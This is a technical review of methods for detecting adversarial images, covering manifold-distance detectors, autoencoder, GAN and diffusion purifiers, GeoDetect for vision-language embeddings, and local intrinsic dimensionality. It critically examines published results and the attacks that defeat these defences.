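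A failed test could also mean that the surface is smooth but very sharply curved near that token. Either possibility makes it hard to measure a perturbation's tangent and normal parts, because the surface must look flat at the scale of the perturbation. Robinson and colleagues report apparent pinch points in Mistral7B's embeddings, shaped like the joints in a string of sausages. A pinch point has no single tangent space, so a perturbation there has no well-defined normal part.

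These results apply to the embeddings of individual tokens, not to photographs or to activations in a network's later layers. But Robinson and colleagues designed the test to work on any set of points, so a defender could run it on the features of natural images before using distance from a manifold to detect adversarial inputs.

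## Detectors that measure distance from the manifold

A detector that measures distance from the data manifold must first learn an approximation of it. Most such detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Train a model on natural data alone, so that everything it produces resembles natural data.
2. Project the input x onto the model by finding a nearby output P(x).
3. Compute the residual ‖x − P(x)‖, and flag the input if the residual is above a threshold.

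These detectors need no examples of attacks, so they aren't tied to any one attack method. However, a large distance from the manifold may come from random noise rather than an attack. A more basic problem is that adversarial perturbations are very small, and the model of the manifold may be too inaccurate to detect them.

### The size problem

Natural images have residuals too, because no learned model reproduces them exactly. Suppose an autoencoder errs by 0.05 per value on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The residual is then 0.05 × √3072 = 2.77. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of only 1.74.

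In the best case for the detector, the projection removes the whole attack, leaving it all in the residual. If the attack is also perpendicular to the model's own error, the residual rises 18%, from 2.77 to √(2.77² + 1.74²) = 3.27. The residuals of natural images can easily differ by more than that, since fur is harder to reconstruct than a clear sky.

Optimised attacks are smaller still. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) needed an average L2 change of only 0.30 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The table below shows how much each attack would raise the residual for two autoencoders. The AUCs assume that natural residuals are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20% of their mean.

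| Attack | L2 length | Rise in residual, error of 0.05 per value | AUC | Rise in residual, error of 0.005 per value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in every value | 1.74 | 18% | 75% | 535% | 100% |
| 2/255 in every value | 0.43 | 1.2% | 52% | 86% | 100% |
| Optimised attack | 0.30 | 0.6% | 51% | 47% | 97% |

The error in the learned manifold must therefore be smaller than the adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, likewise notes that plain reconstruction error works only on large perturbations.

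A more flexible model reproduces natural images more accurately, but it may also reproduce the perturbation, so added flexibility doesn't necessarily improve detection. In the extreme case, a model that copies its input has a residual of zero for every image, attacked or not. The detector needs a model that keeps all the fine detail in natural images but discards equally fine detail that an attacker has added.

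### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to learn a surface. It finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. The first few directions span a flat approximation to the data manifold, and an image's components along the remaining directions make up its residual.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, rescaled each component by how much natural images vary along it:

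wⱼ = (uⱼ · x) / √λⱼ

Here uⱼ is the j-th direction, x is the image minus the average training image, and λⱼ is the variance of the training images along uⱼ. Rescaling partly avoids the size problem, because it magnifies small changes in directions where natural images hardly vary. The score was the variance of the rescaled components from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10 and from the 700th onward for MNIST.

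The AUC was 100% for one-step attacks on both datasets. For iterated attacks it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make attacks that kept the score within one standard deviation of the natural average. They failed for every MNIST digit and for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's scores for one-step MNIST attacks look suspiciously large in hindsight, since every one was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural images. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" traces this to the black frame around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the score's 85 principal components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, and dividing that change by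 a number close to zero produces an enormous score.

The detector therefore relied on the border around MNIST's digits, an artifact of how the dataset was made. An attacker could probably evade it by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

The attacks probably differed in size, which may explain why that result seems to contradict the AUC of 92.8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's one-step attack changed each CIFAR-10 value by 10/255, moving the image a distance of about 2.17, and they kept only images that the classifier assigned to the target class with a probability above one half. Carlini and Wagner searched for the nearest adversarial image, which was an average distance of 0.169 away for their undefended network.

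Hendrycks and Gimpel also didn't test noisy images. About 19% of the squared length of random noise would fall in the last 573 principal components of CIFAR-10, where natural images have almost no variation. Their detector would probably flag noise as readily as an attack of the same size.

An attacker doesn't need the late, low-variance components, though adversarial examples may often use them. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that changed only the first k components, and the detector missed them. They also attacked MNIST classifiers that used only the leading components, a defence that Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed. Fooling the most robust version, which kept 25 components, took almost three times as much distortion as fooling the same kind of network with all 784. But it was still easier to fool than a convolutional network with no defence.

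Applying PCA to hidden layers didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the principal components of a network's inner layers. Its first stage caught 80% of the adversarial examples from an older attack on ImageNet, with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested that stage on their own attack, it caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false positives.

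The detector in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) instead changes an image's least significant components several times and flags the image if any altered copy gets a different label. This is another stability test, so an attack that goes far enough past the decision boundary should evade it.

### Autoencoders and MagNet

Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can learn a curved surface. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders on natural images. Their detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error, and their "reformer" replaces every remaining image with its reconstruction before classification, to try to remove any small perturbation.

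They set the threshold using only natural images, allowing each detector to reject at most 0.1% of MNIST images and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images. They acknowledge that reconstruction error works less well when it is small, so for CIFAR-10 they added a detector that compares the classifier's output for the image with its output for the reconstruction. This detector uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. An image with a tiny perturbation can pass the reconstruction error test but fail this one if removing the perturbation changes the classifier's output.

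With MagNet, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits was above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92% for the other. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. These figures count an image as a success if MagNet either rejected it or classified it correctly, so they aren't detection rates. They also depend on the size of the attack, as the calculation above would suggest. For iterated attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.3% at an L2 budget of 0.25, 83.3% at 0.50, and 99.9% at a max-norm budget of 0.025, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.39.

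MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder probably didn't learn anything like a manifold. It has three small convolutional layers and never reduces the image's resolution. Nothing forces its output onto a low-dimensional surface. Each output pixel depends only on a 7-by-7 patch of the input, so the autoencoder can learn what small patches of natural images look like, but not what a whole object such as a frog looks like. Meng and Chen trained it to remove random noise, and it is closer to a local noise filter than to a projection.

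MagNet fails if the attacker knows its parameters. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and reformer together, with the detectors removed, accuracy fell to almost zero. They then trained eight autoencoders and chose one at random for each test, which raised accuracy to about 81%. An attacker guessing at random would target the wrong autoencoder seven times out of eight, and accuracy in those cases was about 92.5%, so wrong guesses alone would produce roughly this accuracy.

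An attacker can also target many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own, looked for images that fooled all of them, and tested those images on a separately trained copy of MagNet. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

They also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence whose network learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones. In one comparison, the attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the cleaned images were 5.8 away, so the attack had made the projection move images farther from the originals. A learned projection is a neural network, so an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails.

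Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried another way around the size problem. They trained a decoder to reconstruct an MNIST digit from a ten-number code and the classifier's raw scores for the ten digits. An attack changes those scores, so the decoder draws the digit badly even if the attack barely changed the pixels. Using the reconstruction error to detect attacks gave an AUC of 96.2%. Like MagNet's second detector, this method relies largely on a mismatch between the image and its predicted label, so its success is little evidence that distance from the manifold reveals attacks.

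### Generative models and Defense-GAN

The generator G in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. Training adjusts G to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. G's possible outputs form a surface whose dimension is at most the length of z, which fits the idea of a data manifold much better than MagNet's filters do.

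Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, projected an image onto this surface by searching for the code that reproduces it best:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

The search for z* takes a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x, and the remaining error ‖G(z*) − x‖² is the detector's score.

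The search itself can cause errors by getting stuck at a poor code, which leaves a natural image with a large residual even though the generator could have produced a close match. Samangouei and colleagues found that the number of starting points strongly affected detection, and that too many gradient steps could reduce classification accuracy under attack because the reconstruction began to include some of the adversarial noise.

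Samangouei and colleagues tested detection using one-step attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, mostly with a max-norm budget of 0.30. On a 784-pixel image, that budget allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 8.4, about five times the average of 1.64 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on MNIST. Detection worked well at this size, but attacks with very small budgets were difficult to detect without many false positives.

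Even a perfect search wouldn't be enough. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that looks for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong label. On MNIST the attack always succeeded, and the resulting images were on average only 1.46 times as far from the originals as ordinary adversarial examples. Each one is an exact output of the generator, so its true residual is zero. The original digit has a positive residual, because the generator can't draw it perfectly. A perfect projection detector would therefore rate the attack as more natural than the digit.

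This attack didn't work on the real Defense-GAN, whose imperfect search often undid it by moving the image to a different output. A second attack approximated the gradient of the search and cut classification accuracy to 55%. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that the same method reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy by 45% on MNIST and 59% on Fashion-MNIST. These attacks targeted the classification defence and did not have to keep the residual below a threshold. But the zero-residual examples show that improving the generator and the search would not make the detector secure.

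Samangouei and colleagues also warn that the method depends on a well-trained GAN. They demonstrated it on small greyscale images and did not claim it was secure on CIFAR-10.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, which lets it generate an image from pure noise. *Diffusion Models* (2022), a survey, describes DiffPure, a defence that uses this ability to clean an attacked image. DiffPure adds a small amount of random noise to the image, then runs the denoising process to restore it. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the model removes both. A detector can use the difference between the input and the restored image as its residual.

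Diffusion models reproduce photographs far better than earlier generative models, but the size problem remains. The added noise has to be strong enough to hide the attack, and stronger noise also erases more of the image's own detail. The model fills in that detail with a plausible guess, which raises the residual of natural images too.

*DUO* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar images, found that a diffusion denoiser can also plausibly reconstruct images quite different from its training data, so the reconstruction scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily. The method separates them better by also measuring how sensitive the model's internal features are to the input. DUO tests unfamiliar images rather than attacks, but an attacked photograph still shows a familiar subject and should be at least as easy to reconstruct.

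Recent attacks have been very effective against the purification methods that such detectors build on. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that earlier work overestimated the gains from diffusion, and cites a robust accuracy of 16.8% once the evaluation controls for the model's randomness. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack whose smooth, low-frequency changes are closer to the statistics of natural images. Both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. TARO's own purifier did much better, but in three trials of only 64 images each. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar weakness in a diffusion-based detector as a reason for testing batches instead.

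Reconstruction is also fragile when it serves only as a detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied systems that identify AI-generated images by their reconstruction error, the same kind of residual used to detect adversarial inputs. Tiny perturbations changed the reconstruction so much that accuracy fell nearly to chance, and the attacks transferred to other detectors and generators. Neither adversarial training nor diffusion-based purification fixed this.

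An attacker can use a generative model too. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) notes that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial data made by GANs and diffusion models. Such data would be especially hard for a projection detector to catch, since the attacker's model and the defender's may have learned nearly the same manifold.

### GeoDetect and vision-language models

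*GeoDetect* detects adversarial inputs to vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and captions as embeddings and match them by similarity. It compares an input's embedding with those of clean inputs, using four scores, instead of reconstructing images. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the closest k embeddings in a clean batch. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's embedding is from the clean average, relative to how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. The other two are kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and GeoDetect computes LID at several layers.

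The theory starts from the uneven spread of these embeddings, which vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. GeoDetect found this unevenness to be stronger in several vision-language models than in an ordinary image classifier. Besides assuming that clean embeddings lie within α of a manifold, it assumes that clean and attacked embeddings each follow a Gaussian distribution. The attacker tries to make the attacked embeddings as unlike the clean distribution as possible, which approximately means maximising

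(z′ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − z)

where z is the clean embedding, z′ is the attacked one, and Σ describes the variance of clean embeddings in each direction. Movement in low-variance directions counts most, so attacks should push embeddings into directions that clean data rarely use. GeoDetect concludes that attacked embeddings lie at least γ from the manifold, with γ greater than α. Its main theorem adds that if γ is more than 3α, an attacked embedding is on average further from a random clean embedding than the original was.

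### How much the theory assumes

The theory assumes much of what it concludes. Real attackers want a wrong match between picture and text, and leaving the clean distribution is only one way to get it, but the theory treats leaving the distribution as their goal. The theorem also assumes a wide gap, γ > 3α, so it can't explain why attacks would create one.

To conclude that attacks move embeddings away from the manifold, GeoDetect also needs an assumption about the manifold's shape or position. It gives the best attacked embedding as z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where λ is a positive constant. This multiplies each component of z by λ/(s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction. With λ = 1, a component with variance 100 shrinks to about 1% of its size, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 99%. No component grows, and components shrink most in the directions where clean data vary most. If the manifold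 is a flat surface through the origin along those directions, the formula moves the embedding slightly closer to it.

Distance to random clean embeddings also differs from distance to the manifold. If μ is the average clean embedding, the average squared distance from z′ to a random clean embedding is ‖z′ − μ‖² plus the total variance of the clean embeddings. The variance is the same for every input, so only the distance from μ affects how inputs compare. For example, a point just above the centre of a flat disc is off the disc, but it is closer to the disc's average point than a point on the rim is.

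GeoDetect's measurements are more convincing than its theory. In tests of a version of CLIP on ImageNet photographs, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their length in the directions that clean embeddings use least. They also had larger residuals after projection onto the top ten principal components of the clean embeddings. But the clean and attacked distributions differed most along the leading 20 components, so the attacks also changed the embeddings along heavily used directions.

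### GeoDetect's results

GeoDetect tested attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives AUCs for matching ImageNet photographs to class names. The model ALBEF also combines image and text into a fused embedding.

| Model and target of the attack | k-nearest-neighbour | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image embedding | 99.65% | 98.72% | 96.62% | 99.31% |
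| ALBEF, image embedding | 98.60% | 96.78% | 99.94% | 91.85% |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 51.92% | 66.83% | 81.41% | 78.77% |

All four scores detect attacks on the image embedding very well. These attacks directly target the embedding that the detector measures, so they are likely to move it a long way. The nearest-neighbour score is barely better than chance at detecting attacks on the fused embedding. Like kernel density and Mahalanobis distance, it uses only the image embedding, while LID also uses the fused one.

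The nearest-neighbour score did even worse against this attack on a related model, TCL. Its AUC was 32.89% on the Flickr30k photographs and 33.89% on COCO, another photograph collection. Attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory.

GeoDetect also tested attackers who know the detection score and try to lower it, using a different clean batch from the defender's. For attacks on the image embedding, the nearest-neighbour AUC on Flickr30k fell from 99.99% to 67.82% for one version of CLIP and from 99.75% to 51.38% for ALBEF. On COCO, AUCs under adaptive attack were about 68% to 74%. The ALBEF result on Flickr30k is close to the 50% expected from chance, although GeoDetect describes the method as robust in this setting.

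The LID score did better overall, with AUCs from 31.56% to 94.67%. However, in all four tests of attacks on the fused embedding, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. For ALBEF on Flickr30k, the AUC rose from 74.26% to 89.83%. GeoDetect used smaller batches and fewer neighbours in the adaptive tests of ALBEF and TCL, which may explain part of the rise. The adaptive attack may also have failed to lower the score it targeted, in which case an attacker would do better to use the ordinary attack.

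## Local intrinsic dimensionality as a detection signal

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), one of GeoDetect's four scores, measures how fast the number of a point's neighbours grows with distance. Ma and colleagues proposed using it to study adversarial regions and presented their detector as a proof of concept. The detector performed well enough that other researchers soon tested it as a defence.

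### Equal density, different surroundings

Ma and colleagues wanted a measure that could separate points that density cannot. They compare one natural and one adversarial point in a small artificial dataset. Each has 50 nearby neighbours at an average distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the natural point and 4.36 for the adversarial point.

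As a simpler example, suppose one point has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The average distance is 2.5 for both. But the first point's neighbours are spread evenly starting from close by, while the second point has an empty zone around it and all its neighbours lie just beyond that zone, at nearly the same distance.

### From the volume of a ball to an estimate

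Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or 2². Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. In m dimensions, the volumes V₁ and V₂ of two balls with radii r₁ and r₂ satisfy

V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)ᵐ, so m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

The dimension can therefore be read off from the rate of growth. To apply this to data, replace the volume of the ball with F(r), the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. Letting the two radii approach each other gives

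LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the slope of F. The LID at x is the limit of this quantity as r shrinks to zero. If the data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface around x, then F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the formula gives exactly m.

Nobody knows F for real images, so the detector estimates LID from the distances r₁ to rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

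LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]

For distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that, about 1.7. Evenly spaced distances are typical of points on a line, which has dimension 1, and with 20 evenly spaced neighbours the estimate falls to 1.14. For distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average logarithm is only −0.080, and the estimate rises to about 12.5. A point far from the data gets a high estimate because its nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its fourth nearest.

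Multiplying every neighbour distance by ten leaves the LID estimate unchanged. The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, not on how close the neighbours are, so points of equal density can have different LID.

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, point out that the variance of the LID estimate grows with the square of the LID. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 22% of the true value, so high LIDs are the hardest to measure accurately.

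### Does LID reveal the dimension of the adversarial region?

Ma and colleagues interpret an adversarial example's high LID as the dimension of the adversarial region around it. A natural image lies on the data manifold, so its LID should equal the manifold's dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it can use all the dimensions of the input space. Ma and colleagues conclude that the adversarial region has a much higher dimension than the manifold.

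The estimator cannot measure the dimension of an adversarial region, because the detector scores an image using its nearest neighbours in a batch of natural images. If adversarial regions have low probability, almost none of those neighbours lie inside the region. The limit that defines local intrinsic dimensionality also doesn't exist for an image at a distance h from the manifold, because no natural data lie within h of it and F(r) is therefore zero at small radii.

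It is possible to calculate what the formula measures instead. Suppose that natural data spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional surface and that x lies a distance h above it. The part of the surface within distance r of x is a ball of radius √(r² − h²), so F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2), and

LID(r) = m · r² / (r² − h²)

The result depends on the dimension of the data, the height of the point and the radius, but not on the dimension of the adversarial region. The table shows what the estimator would give for a point above a two-dimensional sheet, using many neighbours with the furthest at distance 4.

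| Height above the sheet | Estimated LID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 |
| 3.4 | 13.0 |

The LID estimate reaches 13, even though the sheet and the point lie in three-dimensional space, where no region can have more than three dimensions. A high LID here means that the point's distance from the data is comparable to the spacing between its neighbours.

Ma and colleagues also argue that an adversarial image's neighbours come from several surfaces, such as those of different classes, and together span more dimensions than any one surface. But two flat sheets together still form a two-dimensional set, even if they span more than two dimensions. A point midway between two clusters does get a high dimensionality estimate, because many of its neighbours are at nearly the same distance. In conference slides, they call adversarial examples "dimensionally outliers", and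 "outliers" fits the calculation better than the claim about the region's dimension does.

Lorenz and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this interpretation. They used a network's features to compare the neighbour distances of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images with those of 100 images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Relative to the distance of the furthest neighbour counted, the nearest neighbours of the clean images were much closer than those of the attacked images.

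### One score for each layer

In raw pixel space, an attack changes an image too little for LID to detect, so the network has to magnify the change first. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random photographs are typically about 20 apart. If an image's nearest neighbours in a batch are 10 away, an attack that moves it 0.37 straight off a flat data surface would raise its LID by only about 0.1%.

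Ma and colleagues therefore calculate LID separately at every layer. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 natural images, and make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each one.
2. Run all the images through the classifier and record the activations at each layer.
3. At each layer, estimate every image's LID from its 20 nearest neighbours among the natural images (30 for SVHN, the house numbers).
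4. Train a logistic regression on the LIDs to separate adversarial images from natural and noisy ones.

The CIFAR-10 classifier has 26 layers, counting the input and the final class probabilities, so each image gets 26 scores. LID began to separate adversarial images from the others only in the last few layers, and did so clearly only at the class probabilities. In the plots of individual scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the curves for natural and noisy images coincided. This gives LID an advantage over distance from the manifold, which random noise changes as much as an attack does.

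Against the optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner, LID had a higher AUC than kernel density, dropout uncertainty or a combination of the two:

| Dataset | Density | Dropout | Density and dropout | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.15% | 71.30% | 95.35% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.35% | 91.39% | 93.77% | 98.94% |
| SVHN | 87.41% | 87.13% | 90.66% | 97.60% |

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on the one-step attack could recognise more complex ones. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the average L2 size of each attack:

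| Attack | Average change | AUC, density and dropout | AUC, LID | AUC, LID trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 2.74 | 70.40% | 82.38% | 82.38% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the boundary | 0.48 | 81.33% | 82.51% | 82.30% |
| Basic iterative method, run well past the boundary | 3.39 | 98.90% | 99.78% | 91.61% |
| Saliency-map attack | 3.64 | 88.91% | 95.87% | 89.93% |
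| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.37 | 93.77% | 98.94% | 93.32% |

In the last column, LID kept an impressive AUC of 91.61% on the long-running iterative attack, where dropout uncertainty fell to 2.65%. Ma and colleagues suggest that regions found by different attacks have similar dimensional properties. A more modest conclusion is that these attacks leave images similarly isolated in the late layers.

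How much an attack changes an image is a poor predictor of how well LID detects it. LID was much worse at detecting the one-step attack than Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though the one-step attack changed the images about seven times as much.

### Why the last layer is so informative

A simplified example may help explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack is so easy to detect at its lowest confidence setting. At the final layer, each image is represented by ten class probabilities. The classifier is nearly certain about most natural images, so they cluster tightly around ten points, one for each class. In a batch of 100, an ordinary photograph of a frog has about ten other frogs perhaps 0.01 away, and its other neighbours are about 1.4 away. Its LID, estimated from its 20 nearest neighbours, is about 0.4.

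An attack at the lowest confidence setting stops as soon as the wrong class scores highest. If the classifier gives "frog" and "ship" about 50% each, the image lies halfway between the two clusters, and all 20 of its nearest neighbours are about 0.7 away. If those distances range evenly from 0.69 to 0.71, the image's LID is about 70.

If an attack continues until the classifier assigns "ship" a probability of 99%, the image's representation at this layer ends up among those of natural ship images, and its LID returns to a normal value. The detector then has to rely on earlier layers, where the signal is weaker.

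Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the long-running iterative attack also produces confident mistakes and LID detected it with an AUC of 99.78%. That attack moved images an average distance of 3.39 and may have pushed their activations beyond the range of natural ones. An attacker can produce confident mistakes without moving images that far.

### The detector under stronger tests

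Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by adding LID to the quantity that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises. They ran the attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed on every image. They concluded that targeting LID did not make detection harder.

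*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* interprets the same failures as a fault in the attack. The attack had no limit on how far it could change an image, so it could have replaced a frog with a real photograph of a ship, which the classifier would label a ship and the detector would normally accept. The paper attributes the search's failure to find any such image to the nearest-neighbour calculation, which gives a gradient search misleading directions.

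*Obfuscated Gradients* tested the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector on high-confidence adversarial examples made without any knowledge of the detector. These examples reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% while changing no value in the image by more than 0.015. The detector accepted 97% of them as natural, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. In a comparison of defences that allowed changes of up to 0.031, the paper lists an accuracy of 5% for LID and 47% for adversarial training. It also raises the question of whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

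These results left open whether training on high-confidence attacks would repair the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this by varying κ, the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained one detector for each value of κ and another kind on a mixture of all five values. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Confidence κ | AUC, trained at the same κ | Attacks detected | AUC, trained on mixed κ | Attacks detected |
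|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 84.18% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 83.18% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 82.24% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 82.00% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 82.09% | 41.65% |

Detectors trained on the exact attack and confidence setting still missed more than half of the attacks from κ = 20 upward. Training on the mixture did not help with these attacks, and it sharply reduced the excellent detection rate at κ = 0. On MNIST, the matched detector caught only 58.56% of attacks at κ = 0. Mixed training made detection worse there too, at every setting except κ = 30, where the two rates were almost equal.

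The logistic regression may cause part of this problem because it gives each layer's LID a single weight. Either a high or a low LID at a given layer can count as evidence of an attack, but not both. If low-confidence attacks raise the LID at some layer and high-confidence attacks lower it, no single weight works for both kinds of attack.

Low confidence alone doesn't guarantee detection either. Lu and colleagues also tried the elastic-net attack, which penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, one version reduced the AUC to 82.22%, even though the detector had trained on that same attack.

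They then tested transferred attacks, which are made on one network and used against another. Some of the low detection rates are misleading because they include images that did not fool the target network. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, for example, the detector flagged only 1.01% of the transferred images, but the target classified 96.30% of them correctly. MNIST at κ = 40 is a better test because about 95% of the images fooled the target, and the detector flagged about 35% of those. On CIFAR-10 at the same setting, only about 16% fooled the target, and the published figures imply that the detector caught about 38% of them. Successful transferred attacks therefore usually escape detection, at a rate similar to high-confidence attacks made directly on the target.

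Ma and colleagues responded to both critiques with new experiments on CIFAR-10 networks that use batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's activations on a similar scale. At κ = 40, LID had an AUC of 98.45% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 98.82% against the elastic-net attack. These results show that LID can detect confident attacks on some networks, but they cover only off-the-shelf attacks. They also show that the signal depends on the network as well as the attack. Ma and colleagues repeated that their aim was to characterise adversarial regions, not to propose a perfect detector.

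LID averages the logarithms of the distance ratios, so different patterns of neighbours can produce the same score. Lorenz and colleagues' method, multiLID, uses the same distances but keeps the 20 logarithms at each layer separate. On a network with 13 selected layers, each image then has 260 features instead of 13. A random forest, which can learn more complicated rules than logistic regression, classifies the image from these features.

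Detectors using multiLID reportedly separate clean from attacked images perfectly or nearly perfectly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. However, the detectors were trained on examples of the same attack they were tested on, and neither the training nor the test sets included the noisy copies that Ma and colleagues used. Part of the improvement could therefore come from detecting any change to the pixels, or patterns specific to one attack.

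### What the theory explains

Some theoretical work links LID to how easily an attacker can fool a classifier. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) studied nearest-neighbour classifiers in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. In their setup, an attacker picks a data point z of the desired class that is the k-th nearest neighbour of the original point x, then moves x straight toward z. The attack succeeds when z becomes the nearest neighbour of the moved point.

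They proved that, for a large enough dataset, moving x a fraction δ of the way is enough if δ is below one half and slightly more than

1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

where LID is the value at x. For the 100th nearest neighbour, this is 41% of the distance when the LID is 20, 10% when it is 100 and 1% when it is 1,000. The reason is that neighbour distances bunch together in high dimensions. In two dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically about a tenth as far away as the 100th nearest. In 100 dimensions, it is about 95% as far away, so a small step can reverse their order.

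Amsaleg and colleagues confirmed the trend on artificial data and on network features of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, though the required step shrank less steeply on the photographs than the formula predicts. They conjectured, but did not prove, that deep networks behave similarly. *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, extended the analysis to search engines that return the items most similar to a query, and to attacks that move the query away from a target as well as toward it.

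This theorem uses the LID of the original image to predict which natural images are easy to attack, but an LID-based detector works only if the attack itself raises the LID. If anything, the theorem suggests a difficulty for detection, because the natural images that are easiest to attack already have high LIDs and so are the most likely to cause false alarms.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, addressed the LID after the attack. They considered a natural point a, its perturbed version b and another natural point c. Apart from a small correction, their upper and lower bounds on the LID at b are both

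ln( F(y) / F(s) ) / ln( y / s )

where s is the distance from b to a, y is the distance from b to c, and F describes the distances of natural data from b. This is the ball formula again, with probabilities in place of volumes. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds and the estimated LID all rose as the perturbation grew.

Those perturbations went up to 2.5 times the distance between a and c, where c was the 50th or 500th nearest neighbour of a. An image moved that far would no longer be a slightly altered version of the original. If neighbouring CIFAR-10 images are about 10 apart, Carlini and Wagner's attack covers less than 4% of that distance. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that their bounds become numerically unstable for perturbations close to zero, and they assume that attacks need larger perturbations to work.

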